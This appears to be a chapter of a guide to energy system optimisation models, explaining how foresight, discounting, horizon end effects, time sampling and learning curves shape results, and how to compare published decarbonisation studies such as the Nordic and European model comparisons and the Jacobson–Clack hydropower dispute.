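A model of the whole route to 2050 determines when to build as well as what to build, while a model of a single future year determines only what to build. The result for the whole route depends on how much of the future the solver receives at once, how much weight later costs get, and how the model treats plants that outlast the modelled period. Modellers make these choices before entering any cost figures, and the choices can change the result as much as the figures do.

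### Perfect, limited and myopic foresight

With perfect foresight, the solver receives all future prices, demand and policies at the start and minimises the cost of the whole period:

$$
\min \sum_{m\in M} DF_m\,(C_m+O_m)
$$

Here $M$ is the set of years in which the model can invest, $C_m$ is the cost of building, $O_m$ is the cost of running the system, and $DF_m$ is a discount factor that gives later costs less weight.

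With limited foresight, the solver receives only the next $h$ steps, starting at step $k$:

$$
\min \sum_{m=k}^{k+h-1} DF_m\,(C_m+O_m)
$$

The modeller keeps the decisions for the first step or steps, moves the window forward and solves again. According to *A modeler's guide to handle complexity in energy systems optimization* (2020), this takes far less computing than perfect foresight. Myopic optimisation shrinks the window to a single step. The solver minimises $C_m+O_m$ for each period in turn and takes everything built earlier as given. Construction costs then have to be counted as yearly payments, because few plants could earn back their whole cost in one period.

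Suppose a region has to replace an old power plant in 2030. The table gives the cost of each option in euros per MWh:

| Cost | 2030s | 2040s |
|---|---|---|
| New gas plant: repaying construction | 10 | 10 |
| New gas plant: fuel, upkeep and carbon price | 45 | 80 |
| Wind with storage: all costs | 60 | 60 |

A myopic model builds a gas plant because gas costs 55 euros in the first decade and wind costs 60. In the 2040s a higher carbon price makes the plant too expensive to run, so the model builds wind for 60 euros, with 10 euros still owed on the idle gas plant. The total over the two decades is 125 euros. A model with perfect foresight builds wind at the start, for a total of 120 euros.

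Perfect foresight causes a different distortion when costs are due to fall. Suppose the old plant can keep running at 65 euros, and solar costs 60 euros now but will cost 40 from 2040. A myopic model builds solar at once and pays 60 euros in both decades, or 120 in total. A model with perfect foresight runs the old plant for ten more years and then builds solar, which brings the total down to 105 euros. Waiting makes sense for a small country that buys its panels on the world market, but not for the world as a whole, because panels become cheaper only if somebody builds them. In *Impact of myopic decision-making and disruptive events in power systems planning*, Heuberger, Staffell and colleagues warn against waiting for a "unicorn technology". They found that waiting produced either an oversized power system or one that was far from decarbonised, even if the technology did arrive.

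### Experiments that changed foresight

*Which model features matter?* (2020) compared perfect foresight with myopic optimisation in two European electricity models, keeping everything else the same. The 2050 mixes were almost identical, with onshore wind output differing by less than 3 per cent of total generation. The mixes differed more between 2025 and 2035, when the myopic versions used more onshore wind, while the versions with perfect foresight used gas and left wind sites free for more efficient turbines assumed to become available in 2040. Myopic optimisation raised total cost by 1.0 per cent in one model and 1.6 per cent in the other. When the carbon price rose more slowly, the myopic versions built new coal plants, as in the gas example above, and the cost difference grew to 2.3 and 2.5 per cent.

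*Understanding the vicious cycle of myopic foresight and constrained technology deployment* (Mannhardt, Gabrielli and Sansavini, 2024) reports a much larger effect in a model of European electricity and heating. It compares perfect foresight with a four-year foresight window, and unlimited growth of each technology with growth limited by past construction. Three of the four combinations stayed within the budget of 9.9 billion tonnes of CO2 for 2022 to 2050. The fourth, with short foresight and limited growth, exceeded the budget by 26 per cent and cost 23 per cent more than the case with perfect foresight and unlimited growth. The cost difference therefore reflects the growth limits as well as the shorter foresight.

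The way each study limited emissions probably explains much of the contrast. In the first, a carbon price applied in every period, which favoured early emission cuts even in a myopic model. In the second, the main limit was a cap on total emissions over the whole time horizon, which did not affect a four-year plan until the budget had almost run out. By then, growth limits prevented a quick response. Mannhardt and colleagues point out that a yearly emission path already contains the result of long-term planning. A myopic model that follows such a path therefore has some foresight built in.

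It is hard to establish which assumption is more realistic. When Mannhardt and colleagues started their model in 2016, its emissions totalled 6.8 billion tonnes by the end of 2021 with perfect foresight and unlimited growth, and 10.5 billion with short foresight and limited growth. Actual emissions were 9.5 billion, which is closer to the second result. But European governments had never adopted the emissions budget used in the model, so they may have planned well ahead for a weaker target.

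The size of a percentage difference in cost also depends on which cost it is measured against. In *Myopic versus perfect foresight target setting for Indonesia's net zero electricity transition*, Yuwono, Kranzl and colleagues (2025) modelled Indonesian electricity to 2100. They compared emission targets fixed in advance with a path that the solver chose within the same cumulative limit. The fixed targets raised the additional cost of decarbonisation by 2.7 to 32 per cent, but raised the total cost of the system by at most 2.4 per cent.

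### Discounting

With a discount rate $d$ and a base year $m_0$, the discount factor for year $m$ is $DF_m=1/(1+d)^{m-m_0}$. Ruiz Manuel and colleagues calculate that 1,000 euros spent in 2050 count as 671 euros in 2010 terms at a rate of 1 per cent, 142 euros at 5 per cent and 22 euros at 10 per cent. Rates between 2 and 10 per cent are common in the literature, so the same future expense can have very different weights in two studies that both use common rates.

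A high discount rate favours delaying investment. At 5 per cent, postponing a 1,000-euro investment by 20 years reduces its present cost to 377 euros. Waiting is therefore cheaper unless keeping the old equipment running costs more than the 623 euros saved. Higher discount rates often delay low-carbon technologies because these need a lot of money at the start.

Discounting can even remove the advantage of foresight. In the gas example, each year of the 2040s comes ten years after its counterpart in the 2030s, so its costs count for 61 per cent as much at a rate of 5 per cent and 39 per cent at a rate of 10 per cent. The yearly costs in the table stay the same:

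| Discount rate | Gas first, then wind | Wind throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 125 | 120 |
| 5% | 98 | 97 |
| 10% | 82 | 83 |

At discount rates above about 7 per cent, a model with perfect foresight also builds the gas plant, although its data show that the plant will stand idle after ten years. A reader who finds a short-lived fossil plant in a result should therefore check the discount rate as well as the type of foresight. Koutsandreas and Keppo studied short horizons, discount rates and plans that change depending on when planners make them for Greece's power sector, and found higher costs and lock-in to inferior pathways.

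### What happens at the end of the horizon

Energy systems continue after 2050, but the sum in the objective function stops there. This causes end effects, which are distortions in investment decisions near the end of the modelled period. Without a correction, the model charges a new plant its full construction cost but counts only the few years of output that remain. The sample wind turbine and the two invented plants from the discussion of interest rates show how this changes the ranking. The table gives their costs in euros per MWh at 7 per cent interest:

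| Years over which the plant must repay its cost | Wind | Gas | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its full lifetime | 44 | 47 | 56 |
| 10 | 70 | 58 | 96 |
| 5 | 116 | 76 | 154 |

If a model ends ten years after construction, gas appears cheaper than wind, even though wind is cheapest over a full lifetime. This distortion favours plants that are cheap to build and expensive to run. Ruiz Manuel and colleagues say it is not uncommon for studies to leave it uncorrected, and name Trutnevyte's British hindcast as an example.

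Modellers have two standard corrections. The first spreads the construction cost over the plant's lifetime in equal yearly payments and counts only those that fall within the horizon. Each payment is the construction cost multiplied by the capital recovery factor introduced earlier, $r/(1-(1+r)^{-n})$. Take a plant that costs 1,000 euros, lasts 30 years and enters service ten years before the horizon ends. At 5 per cent, the yearly payment is 65 euros. The ten payments within the horizon, discounted to the year of construction, are worth 502 euros, so the model counts about half of the cost. The lifetime $n$ must be the full 30 years. If the modeller enters 10 instead, the discounted payments add up to 1,000 euros and the model counts the full cost.

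The other correction charges the full cost at the start and subtracts a salvage value for the years that remain after the horizon. At the end of the horizon, 20 payments of 65 euros are still due, and they are worth 811 euros at that point. Discounting this over ten years gives a salvage value of 498 euros. Subtracting it from the full cost again leaves a charge of 502 euros.

| Treatment | Charge for a 1,000-euro plant (euros) |
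|---|---|
| No correction | 1,000 |
| Ten of 30 yearly payments | 502 |
| Salvage value discounted from the end of the horizon | 502 |
| Salvage value subtracted without discounting | 189 |

The approach in the last row is a mistake that makes late investments look far too cheap. Wang and Tejada-Arango (2025) show in *Discounting Approaches in Multi-Year Investment Modelling for Energy Systems* that the two correct methods are mathematically equivalent if the model includes every year.

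Both corrections reduce end effects without removing them, because they reflect a plant's original cost, not its future value. A gas plant that enters service in 2045 gets credit for its remaining lifetime even if climate policy will soon force it to close. A wind farm from the same year gets credit for its unpaid construction cost, but none for the extra fuel it will save if gas becomes expensive in the 2050s. Ruiz Manuel and colleagues add that storage, ageing equipment, carbon budgets and falling technology costs also link the years before and after the cut-off.

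Modellers can deal with this distortion more thoroughly by running the model beyond the year they care about and ignoring the results for the extra years. Holding demand and costs constant after 2050 removes much of the distortion, so they do not need a forecast for the 2060s. *A Mean Field Game for Capacity Expansion Modeling* (2025) shows the effect of the horizon in a simplified electricity market where investors earn nothing after the final year. With a 20-year horizon, capacity quickly approached the level it would reach with no end date and stayed near it for most of the period. With a five-year horizon, capacity rose briefly but never reached that level, then declined as plants aged.

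The number of extra years a model needs depends partly on the discount rate. Ruiz Manuel and colleagues give an example of two options whose costs alternate, so which one is cheaper depends on where the calculation stops. Without discounting, the preferred option keeps switching however far the horizon extends. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, it stops switching after about 17 years. A higher rate would make it stop sooner, but only by giving less weight to the people who pay the later costs.

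### Investment steps of five or ten years

Few large models can make new investment decisions for every year, so many make them only every five or ten years. The modeller then has to choose how to estimate the years in between. Suppose annual emissions fall from 100 million tonnes in 2030 to 50 million in 2040. A model that holds the 2030 value constant until the next step counts 1,000 million tonnes for the decade, while one that draws a straight line between the two values counts 750 million. The same plants in 2030 and 2040 could therefore stay well within a carbon budget under one method and use it up under the other. TIMES offers a straight-line method, while PyPSA and Temoa hold values constant between steps.

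Long time steps also extend the lives of plants in the model. A plant with seven years left at the start of a ten-year step may stay in service for all ten. Temoa compensates by keeping only 70 per cent of the plant's capacity throughout the step. That gives roughly the right total output, but the results don't show the three years when the plant is gone and the region needs a replacement.

Using one year to represent several can also distort costs. Wang and Tejada-Arango explain that models tend to discount all of those years as if they were the first. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, this overstates running costs by 10 per cent for a five-year step and 23 per cent for a ten-year step. If the model charges construction as a lump sum, the error makes fuel-burning plants look too expensive compared with wind and solar.

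### Sampled hours and weather years

The choice of hours within each year can matter more than foresight. *Which model features matter?* also compared all 8,760 hours of a year with a sample of 384 hours, made up of four consecutive days from each season. In one model, onshore wind supplied 47 per cent of electricity in 2050 with the sample and 31 per cent with the full year. The sample had the right annual totals for demand and wind output, but not the right frequency of calm weather during high demand. The storage equations also joined the sampled blocks, so the last sampled day of spring was followed immediately by the first sampled day of summer. A second model, which relied less on long-term storage, was less sensitive to the choice of hours.

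Better sampling can avoid some of this. Mannhardt and colleagues reduced each year to 100 representative time steps but tracked the level of storage in the original order of the hours, so the model could still store energy in summer for use in winter.

A model that covers every hour of a year still uses the weather of only that year. If a long, cold and calm spell occurs in one winter out of ten, a model that uses one of the other nine will not include the back-up plants needed only for that spell. Using many weather years, as *Climate2Energy* does, solves this but makes the model much larger.

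Even myopic models usually have perfect foresight within each year. They can fill a hydrogen store in October to exactly the level that February will require, whereas a real operator has to keep a reserve in case February is worse. *On long-duration storage, weather uncertainty and limited foresight* (2025) isolates this effect by comparing a model that has perfect foresight of the weather to one that has limited foresight. The limited-foresight version solved millions of monthly subproblems for a single target year, which helps explain why most modellers accept the assumption of perfect foresight.

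### Costs that fall with deployment

In the solar example, perfect foresight led to waiting because the cost fell on a fixed date. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) calls this type of cost decline exogenous learning. With endogenous learning, the cost depends on how much the model has already built, usually through Wright's law, so waiting alone doesn't lower it.

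Endogenous learning, in which unit costs fall as more units are built, makes the problem much harder to solve. The cost of new electrolysers is their number multiplied by their unit cost, and both are now unknown, so the problem is no longer linear and can have several local minima. The first units may be worth their cost only if many more follow, so a solver that compares small changes could reject a technology that belongs in the cheapest system.

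In *Endogenous learning for green hydrogen in a sector-coupled energy model for Europe*, Zeyen, Victoria and Brown (2022) compared three ways of handling technology costs under a carbon budget for 1.5 °C of warming. In the sequential method, they solved the model with fixed costs, updated the costs based on what it had built, and repeated this until the costs settled.

| Method | Electrolysers in 2025 (GW) | Total cost compared with endogenous learning | Solving time |
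|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost path | 20 | Up to 13% higher | 1 minute |
| Sequential updates | 20 | Up to 7% higher | Under 1 hour |
| Endogenous learning | 214 | | 21 hours |

The sequential method produced nearly the same electrolyser cost in 2050 as endogenous learning, at 79 euros per kW compared with 75. It still delayed construction, because the costs within each run did not depend on how much capacity was built. Better cost projections alone would therefore not remove the delay.

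Zeyen and colleagues set no limit on how fast electrolyser capacity could grow, and they describe the resulting early boom, which reaches 435 GW by 2030, as clearly unrealistic. They also assumed that only construction in Europe makes electrolysers cheaper. If China and the United States build them too, Europe gains less by building early, and a fixed cost path may be more accurate.

Growth limits also discourage waiting. Going from 10 to 100 GW takes about 19 years if capacity can grow by at most 13 per cent a year, and nine years if the limit is 29 per cent. These are the fastest rates that Mannhardt and colleagues found for onshore wind and solar in Europe. Their model applied the rate to a stock of experience that fades by 10 per cent a year, so 1 GW built in 2000 counted as only 0.12 GW in 2020. A country that stops building therefore loses some of its ability to start again. With perfect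 foresight, limiting growth to 13 per cent raised the carbon price needed in 2050 from 168 to 418 euros per tonne.

### What most studies do

Ruiz Manuel and colleagues reviewed 308 studies that each used a single model at national scale or above. Of these, 71 per cent used perfect foresight, 11 per cent myopic optimisation and 2 per cent limited foresight. Most of the studies therefore used models prone to delaying investment until technology becomes cheaper, and only 5 per cent included endogenous learning, which would correct this.

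End effects also get little attention. Of the 181 studies with enough detail, only 15 reported extending the model beyond the target year. Horizons seem to be getting shorter by about one year per year of publication, which would happen if modellers kept 2050 as the final year while the starting year moved forward. A wind turbine with a 25-year life that enters service in 2027 would run until 2052, two years after such a model ends.

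The review also found that modellers tend to trade foresight for detail. Studies with perfect foresight had a median of 16 time steps per year and one region, compared with 2,920 time steps and nine regions for studies with myopic or limited foresight. When a myopic study and one with perfect foresight recommend different amounts of wind, the cause may therefore be the sampled hours or the missing power lines between regions. Limited foresight could be a compromise, since Mannhardt and colleagues found that a ten-year window was enough to stay within the carbon budget for a wide range of growth rates.

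## Comparing a result with other published studies

A planner with one optimisation result will usually want to know whether other studies reached the same answer. Published figures can differ because the studies counted different things, used different inputs or built their models differently. Differences in counting reveal nothing about the energy system, so it makes sense to remove them first. A careful comparison has six steps:

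1. Choose the studies by a rule, and write the rule down before looking at the results.
2. Obtain each study's inputs as well as its outputs.
3. Convert all figures to the same region, year, sectors, units, currency and emission boundaries.
4. Compare the inputs.
5. Compare the outputs, and calculate how much of each gap comes from the inputs.
6. Judge what the rest of the gap means.

If modelling teams cooperate, they can run all their models on identical inputs. Anyone working from published papers has to make a non-harmonised comparison, in which each study keeps its own inputs.

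### Choosing the studies

So many scenarios have been published that a reader can find some to support almost any result. A rule for selecting studies guards against this. For example, the rule might include all peer-reviewed studies since 2022 that model a country's whole electricity system to 2050 with a net-zero target. It should also set how many scenarios to take from each study. If one team published twelve scenarios and three other teams published one each, including them all would give the first team 80 per cent of the weight.

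Selecting studies by a strict rule can take a lot of work. For their review, Ruiz Manuel and colleagues searched a database of academic papers for fixed combinations of terms and found 3,632 records, of which 2,591 were articles or reviews in English. After screening these with a machine-learning tool that ranks papers by likely relevance, they kept 855. They could not access 30 of these and examined the 500 that the tool ranked highest. In the end, 330 met all the criteria, including 308 that each used a single model. The rule excluded government reports, so the review can't be used to compare the quality of official and academic modelling. But another team could check the list by applying the same rule.

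Fejzic and colleagues used a looser rule for their comparison of Nordic models. They looked for models in active use that had a recent scenario reaching, or nearly reaching, climate neutrality by 2050. Each modelling team then picked one of its own existing scenarios. The selection was meant to cover a variety of methods, so the share of models that agree on a result is not a probability. The eight models are also not fully independent, since two are versions of Balmorel and two others run on TIMES.

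### What papers leave out

Readers often cannot find the information they need. Ruiz Manuel and colleagues marked an item as unclear when a paper did not allow a definite answer:

| Item | Unclear in (of 308 studies) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Number of time steps in a year | 85 | 27.6% |
| Whether technology costs depend on deployment | 55 | 17.9% |
| Type of foresight | 46 | 14.9% |
| Number of regions | 46 | 14.9% |
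| Mathematical form, such as linear | 45 | 14.6% |
| Number of investment steps | 12 | 3.9% |
| Target year | 6 | 1.9% |

The gap at the top of the table is serious. In the experiment with sampled hours described earlier, the choice of hours changed onshore wind's share of a model's electricity from 31 to 47 per cent. Readers of more than a quarter of the studies could not tell whether a difference of that size came from the time steps.

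Of the 308 studies reviewed, only 181 (59 per cent) were clear about foresight, regions, time steps, investment steps and the years covered. The review did not check whether papers published their cost, demand and resource figures, which readers also need to compare results. The share of studies that readers could compare in full is therefore probably below 59 per cent.

The problem is mostly that modellers describe their models unclearly. Two people reading the same paper for the review sometimes disagreed about the model's foresight or mathematical form, but excluding the unclear cases removed these disagreements. Some papers named a software framework without giving the settings, although most frameworks allow many. Others cited several versions of a model with different settings, or documents that were no longer online.

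A reader can look for the missing figures in supplementary files or the model's code, or ask the modellers. If that fails, it is better to leave part of the gap unexplained than to guess. The Nordic teams put all their outputs in a public archive, which lets others repeat the comparison but does not replace a full list of inputs.

### Aligning the boundaries

Energy units are the easiest to convert. One exajoule (EJ) is 278 TWh, and one million tonnes of oil equivalent is 11.6 TWh. Costs need adjusting for inflation as well as the exchange rate. Suppose one study gives a solar cost of 60 dollars per MWh in 2015 prices, and another gives 70 euros in 2025 prices. If American prices rose by 35 per cent between those years and a euro was worth 1.15 dollars in 2025, the 60 dollars become 81 dollars, or about 70 euros, so the two studies agree.

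Differences in definitions can be more misleading than differences in units. "Electricity demand" may mean the electricity that final customers buy or all the electricity that the system has to generate. The region in the earlier example, with electric cars and hydrogen boilers, needs 76 TWh of electricity. Customers buy only about 13 TWh of that, for their cars, and the other 63 TWh goes into electrolysers, which energy statistics usually count as part of the supply system. Two studies of this region could therefore report demand figures that differ by a factor of about six and both be right.

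Emissions have the most boundaries to check. The table shows how Mikropoulos, Roelfsema and colleagues (2025), in *Examining pathways for a climate neutral Europe by 2050*, expressed a single climate target for the European Union and the United Kingdom in three ways, in million tonnes of CO2 equivalent:

| What the total includes | 1990 | 2030 target | 2050 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| All greenhouse gases, with forests and land use | 5,413 | 2,435 | Under 25 |
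| All greenhouse gases, without forests and land use | 5,659 | 2,640 | 350–500 |
| CO2 only, without forests and land use | 4,475 | Under 2,000 | Under 200 |

Two studies may describe the same climate-neutral Europe even if one reports emissions of 400 million tonnes in 2050 and the other reports 20 million. The higher figure excludes absorption by forests, which offsets most of those emissions.

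Comparing figures for a past year is a good way to catch differences that don't come from assumptions about the future. If two models disagree about emissions in 2015, the cause must be a difference in boundaries or data sources, or an error, and it will probably affect the 2050 figures too.

### Comparing inputs before outputs

Suppose two more studies cover the region in the small example. Wind costs 50 euros per MWh and nuclear 62 in all three, but the other inputs differ:

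| | Study A (small example) | Study B | Study C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand (TWh) | 100 | 120 | 105 |
| Wind potential (TWh) | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Solar cost (euros per MWh) | 60 | 55 | 60 |
| Wind output (TWh) | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Solar output (TWh) | 40 | 30 | 15 |
| Annual cost (million euros) | 5,400 | 6,150 | 5,400 |
| Average cost (euros per MWh) | 54 | 51 | 51 |

Studies A and C report the same annual cost, but from different inputs. C has 5 TWh more demand, which adds 300 million euros, and 30 TWh more wind potential, which saves 300 million. These effects cancel out in the cost, but the amount of solar still differs by more than half. Comparing the inputs first would show that the matching costs are not evidence that the studies agree.

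Which system is more expensive can also depend on the output compared. The system in Study B costs 750 million euros a year more than the one in Study A, but almost 3 euros less per MWh.

### Attributing the gap

One can explain the 750 million euro difference between studies A and B by replacing A's inputs with B's one at a time. Changing demand first adds 1,200 million euros. Raising the wind potential then saves 300 million, and lowering the solar cost saves another 150 million. In the reverse order, lowering the solar cost saves 200 million, raising the wind potential saves 150 million and changing demand adds 1,100 million. Both sets of figures add up to 750 million, and neither is more correct.

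The order matters because the inputs interact. A lower solar cost saves 5 euros on every MWh of solar, and the amount of solar depends on the other two inputs. Similarly, an extra MWh of wind saves 10 euros if it replaces solar at 60 euros, but only 5 if solar already costs 55. Three inputs can change in six orders:

| Order of changes | Demand | Wind potential | Solar cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand, potential, cost | +1,200 | −300 | −150 |
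| Demand, cost, potential | +1,200 | −150 | −300 |
| Potential, demand, cost | +1,200 | −300 | −150 |
| Potential, cost, demand | +1,100 | −300 | −50 |
| Cost, demand, potential | +1,100 | −150 | −200 |
| Cost, potential, demand | +1,100 | −150 | −200 |
| Average | +1,150 | −225 | −175 |

The averages in the last row are Shapley values. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them to divide the proceeds of cooperation among several players according to what each one adds. In symbols, the share of input $i$ is

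$$
\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[C(S\cup\{i\})-C(S)\big]
$$

Here $N$ is the set of $n$ inputs that differ, $S$ is a group of inputs that have already changed, and $C(S)$ is the minimum cost after those changes. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$. In a third of the orders, demand changes first and adds 1,200 million euros to the cost. In another third, it changes last and adds 1,100 million. In the remaining third, it changes second and adds 1,200 million if the potential changed first, or 1,100 million if the solar cost did. The average increase from demand is 1,150 million euros.

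Shapley values always add up to the whole gap and do not depend on an arbitrary order, but they are still a convention for sharing out interactions, so it helps to report the range as well. The lower solar cost accounts for 175 million euros on average, but this varies between 50 and 300 million depending on the order in which the assumptions are changed.

The calculation takes one model run for each combination of old and new inputs, so three inputs require eight runs and ten require 1,024. Modellers can reduce the number of runs by changing related inputs together, such as all technology costs.

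A reader who cannot run the model may still be able to approximate the cost difference from study A's shadow prices (60 euros per MWh for demand and 10 for the wind limit) and its 40 TWh of solar. Multiplying each by the corresponding difference in inputs gives +1,200, −300 and −200 million euros, or 700 million in total. The missing 50 million comes from interactions between the input differences.

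The same method works for the technology mix. Solar output is 10 TWh lower in study B than in study A. Higher demand adds 20 TWh, the larger wind potential removes 30 TWh, and the difference in solar cost has no effect. These figures don't depend on the order in which the assumptions are changed, because solar supplies whatever demand is left after wind.

Now suppose study B had reported 6,300 million euros. With all of B's known inputs, model A would still calculate 6,150 million, leaving 150 million unexplained. Study B may have used another, unpublished input, or its model may balance supply and demand hour by hour and so need more storage. If two models produce different mixes even with the same inputs, the test for near-optimal solutions described earlier helps show whether the difference matters.

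Tracing a gap between two studies' results to their inputs does not show which study's inputs are better. If one study uses 60 TWh as the limit on wind generation in the region and the other uses 90 TWh, someone has to study the land to find out which figure is more accurate.

### Eight Nordic models with their own inputs

Fejzic and colleagues compared eight models' results for the power sectors of Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden in 2030, 2040 and 2050. They converted the results to a template with shared variable names and units, but left the models' inputs as they were. A government adviser comparing the studies would be working with the same inputs, but would also have to convert the results.

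The models in the comparison implemented the "climate-neutral scenario" in different ways. OSeMBE and both versions of Balmorel used a rising carbon price, which in one version of Balmorel goes to infinity in 2050. ON-TIMES used an emission limit. In highRES, the electricity system across the European countries modelled had to remove about 80 million tonnes more CO2 than it emitted, to compensate for other sectors.

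Wind power is the clearest common result. By 2050, onshore wind makes up about 40 per cent of generating capacity across the models and offshore wind another 12 per cent. Onshore wind grows in all four countries.

The models agree more on the direction of change than on the amount. One version of Balmorel used up its onshore wind potential in almost every country and year, and LUT-ESTM did so in all four countries in 2050. LUT-ESTM had higher limits, so it built more. Where a model reaches its limit, its wind capacity reflects the modellers' assumption about available land. The Backbone-NEM model took its plant capacities from a scenario by European grid operators and optimised only how to run them, so its wind capacity is an input and not evidence that wind is the cheapest choice.

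The models give similar results for offshore wind in Denmark, and the range narrows over time. In Norway, the range widens towards 2050. The Norwegian coast needs floating turbines even close to shore, and these are cost-effective in some models but not in others. The highest figure comes from IFE-TIMES-Norway, which assumes a lot of industrial growth, tightly limits onshore wind and allows offshore turbines to supply oil and gas platforms. Only three models include any offshore wind in Sweden by 2050, and only two include any in Finland.

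None of the models builds new nuclear plants. This is not a strong finding, since several teams had prohibited new plants because of national policies and most models represented only conventional reactors. Results for existing plants differ, mainly because the teams assumed different plant lifetimes and policies. Finland keeps some reactors in four models, while Sweden keeps them only in OSeMBE. Fejzic and colleagues therefore warn against drawing general conclusions about nuclear power from their comparison.

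The results differ most on carbon capture and storage (CCS), which traps CO2 from a plant's exhaust and stores it underground. Only three models had CCS results by country. ON-TIMES and OSeMBE gave similar amounts for 2030, but the results for 2050 differed widely. IFE-TIMES-Norway had by far the highest figure because its scenario includes storing the CO2 from producing hydrogen for export. Most of that difference comes from the choice of scenario, but a reader could easily mistake it for a disagreement about the technology.

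Power-sector emissions in 2050 are positive in some models, zero in others and negative in a few. They are negative in OSeMBE because some of its power plants burn biomass with CCS. The biomass took CO2 from the air as it grew, so storing the CO2 from burning it removes some from the atmosphere. OSeMBE has no large-scale energy storage or hydrogen, which leaves few other ways to back up wind power without emissions. It also covers all of Europe and places much of this biomass use in the Nordic countries, with little or none in other regions. Its Nordic emissions therefore depend partly on how it distributes generation among countries, and there is no reason to expect the same figure from a purely Nordic model.

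Nobody reran the models with each other's inputs, so Fejzic and colleagues cannot calculate how much each assumption contributed to the differences. They can still rule out some causes. Solar capacity varies widely, for example, but different resource limits cannot explain most of the spread because only ON-TIMES reached a limit on solar potential, and only in Norway. Costs are a likelier cause. ON-TIMES built relatively little solar and used cost figures from 2021.

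A planner could reasonably use this comparison to justify work on wind permits and power lines, which most of the systems would need. It is much less useful for deciding how many gigawatts to build or whether to invest in CCS.

### Seven European models with some shared inputs

Mikropoulos and colleagues gave seven European models the same population, economic growth and climate targets, but technology costs and system boundaries still differed between the models. One of them, HEB, calculates heating demand in buildings and only supplied data to other models. The teams ran one scenario with current policies and another that reaches climate neutrality in 2050, and compared the results with official European Commission scenarios.

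In the check on a past year, 2015, the official scenario had about 50 per cent more CO2 emissions from industry than the models. Mikropoulos and colleagues traced this mainly to process emissions, which come from chemical reactions such as those in cement-making, and to emissions from fossil fuels used as raw materials. These make up 21 per cent of industrial emissions in the official scenario and much less in the models. When the team excluded process emissions, the deviations shrank to 10 per cent at most.

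A quick calculation suggests that process and feedstock emissions were not the only cause. If the models' figure is 100, the official one is 150, and the 21 per cent of it that comes from process and feedstock emissions is about 32. Removing these emissions would close less than two-thirds of the gap. The recalculation multiplied the official scenario's fuel use by a standard carbon content for each fuel, so it probably also removed differences in those carbon contents. Neither of these accounting differences is evidence about how European industry could decarbonise.

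Matching totals can also hide differences between sectors. The region in IMAGE, an integrated assessment model, covers 43 European countries, so its energy use should exceed the official figure. For 2015 it was 8 per cent higher in industry and 2 per cent higher in buildings, but 12 per cent lower in transport. The low transport figure made IMAGE's total lower than expected. This may be partly because IMAGE's transport figures are closer to those of the EU's statistics office, while the official scenario is closer to the IEA's.

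After these checks, some differences in the results for 2050 still come from boundaries, while others come from inputs or from the models themselves:

| Difference in 2050 | Size | Main cause | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro-Calliope has the highest final energy use | About 15 EJ of additional uses | It includes international shipping and aviation, and raw materials for industry | Boundary |
| Nuclear share of electricity with climate neutrality | 0 to 24% | EnergyPLAN assumes no nuclear, and Euro-Calliope follows national phase-out plans | Input |
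| Electricity generation with climate neutrality, compared with current policies | From 6% lower to nearly double | Some models make large amounts of hydrogen and synthetic fuels from electricity | Model structure |

The difference in electricity generation matters most to planners. In IMAGE and PROMETHEUS, the two integrated assessment models, generation is 4 to 6 per cent lower with climate neutrality than with current policies. In Euro-Calliope and PyPSA-Eur, it nearly doubles. The integrated assessment models include no synthetic fuels made from electricity, so their scenarios retain more fossil fuels and offset the emissions with CCS and biomass. Converting units or regions would not remove this gap. Before a government can work out how many power lines to build, it has to decide whether it expects to use such fuels.

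The models broadly agreed on some results for the climate-neutral scenario. Electricity supplies 50 to 57 per cent of final energy by 2050, and in most models final energy use falls by 32 to 42 per cent from 2015. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the models were independent, because Euro-Calliope and EnergyPLAN both used heating demand from HEB and transport demand from DESSTINEE, another model in the group.

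Even this careful study compares figures that cover different sets of countries. The models' results for final energy use in 2030 range from 33 to 43 EJ, so the study concludes that they miss the EU's limit of about 32 EJ. But the limit applies to the EU's 27 members, while all the models also include the United Kingdom, and IMAGE includes many other countries. The United Kingdom's energy use alone would more than account for the 1 EJ by which IMAGE exceeds the limit.

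### The dispute over American hydropower

Disagreement over a single input can undermine a whole study. In *Low-cost solution to the grid reliability problem*, Jacobson, Delucchi and colleagues (2015) modelled a United States that gets almost all its energy from wind, water and sunlight, and found that the system could meet demand at all times and at low cost. In *Evaluation of a proposal for reliable low-cost grid power*, Clack, Qvist and colleagues (2017) argued that the study contained errors that invalidated its results.

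Clack and colleagues' best-known objection concerns hydropower. The study's data implied a maximum output of about 145 GW, but one of its graphs showed more than 1,300 GW. They considered this a modelling error. According to E&E News' *Can the world run on clean power?*, Jacobson replied that the study deliberately assumed dam operators would add turbines, generators and transformers so that they could release water faster when the system needed it.

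The reply is consistent with the physics. The study assumed 402 TWh of hydropower a year, enough to run at 1,300 GW for almost 13 days. Dams could save water for those hours if they had enough turbines. However, the 2015 paper did not make this assumption clear and left out the cost of the extra turbines, so readers could not tell the assumption from a mistake.

If we treat the figure as an assumption, we still need to check whether it is plausible. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Hydropower Vision* estimates that American hydropower could grow from 101 GW to nearly 150 GW by 2050, including plants that store energy by pumping water uphill. This fits the 145 GW in the study's data but is less than an eighth of the peak in the graph. Clack and colleagues add that larger water releases would conflict with environmental rules and require new tunnels and pipes at the dams.

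Other parts of the dispute are about which region the study covered and how a table was labelled. American hydropower had produced an average of 281 TWh a year over 25 years and never more than 357 TWh, well below the assumed 402 TWh. According to Clack (2020), Jacobson says that the study included Canadian hydropower, although the paper describes its region as the contiguous United States. If Canada was included, the American average is the wrong benchmark. Clack and colleagues also found up to 1,944 GW of flexible demand in a graph, although a table appeared to set a maximum of 1,064 GW. Jacobson replies that the table lists averages. A peak of 1,944 GW is compatible with an average of 1,064 GW, so a clear column heading might have prevented this argument. Clack still rejects both explanations.

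The cost estimate also depends heavily on the discount rate. The study used rates of 3 to 4.5 per cent. Clack and colleagues calculate that rates of 6 to 9 per cent could double the cost of electricity, from 11 to 22 cents per kWh. This objection does not depend on the hydropower assumption.

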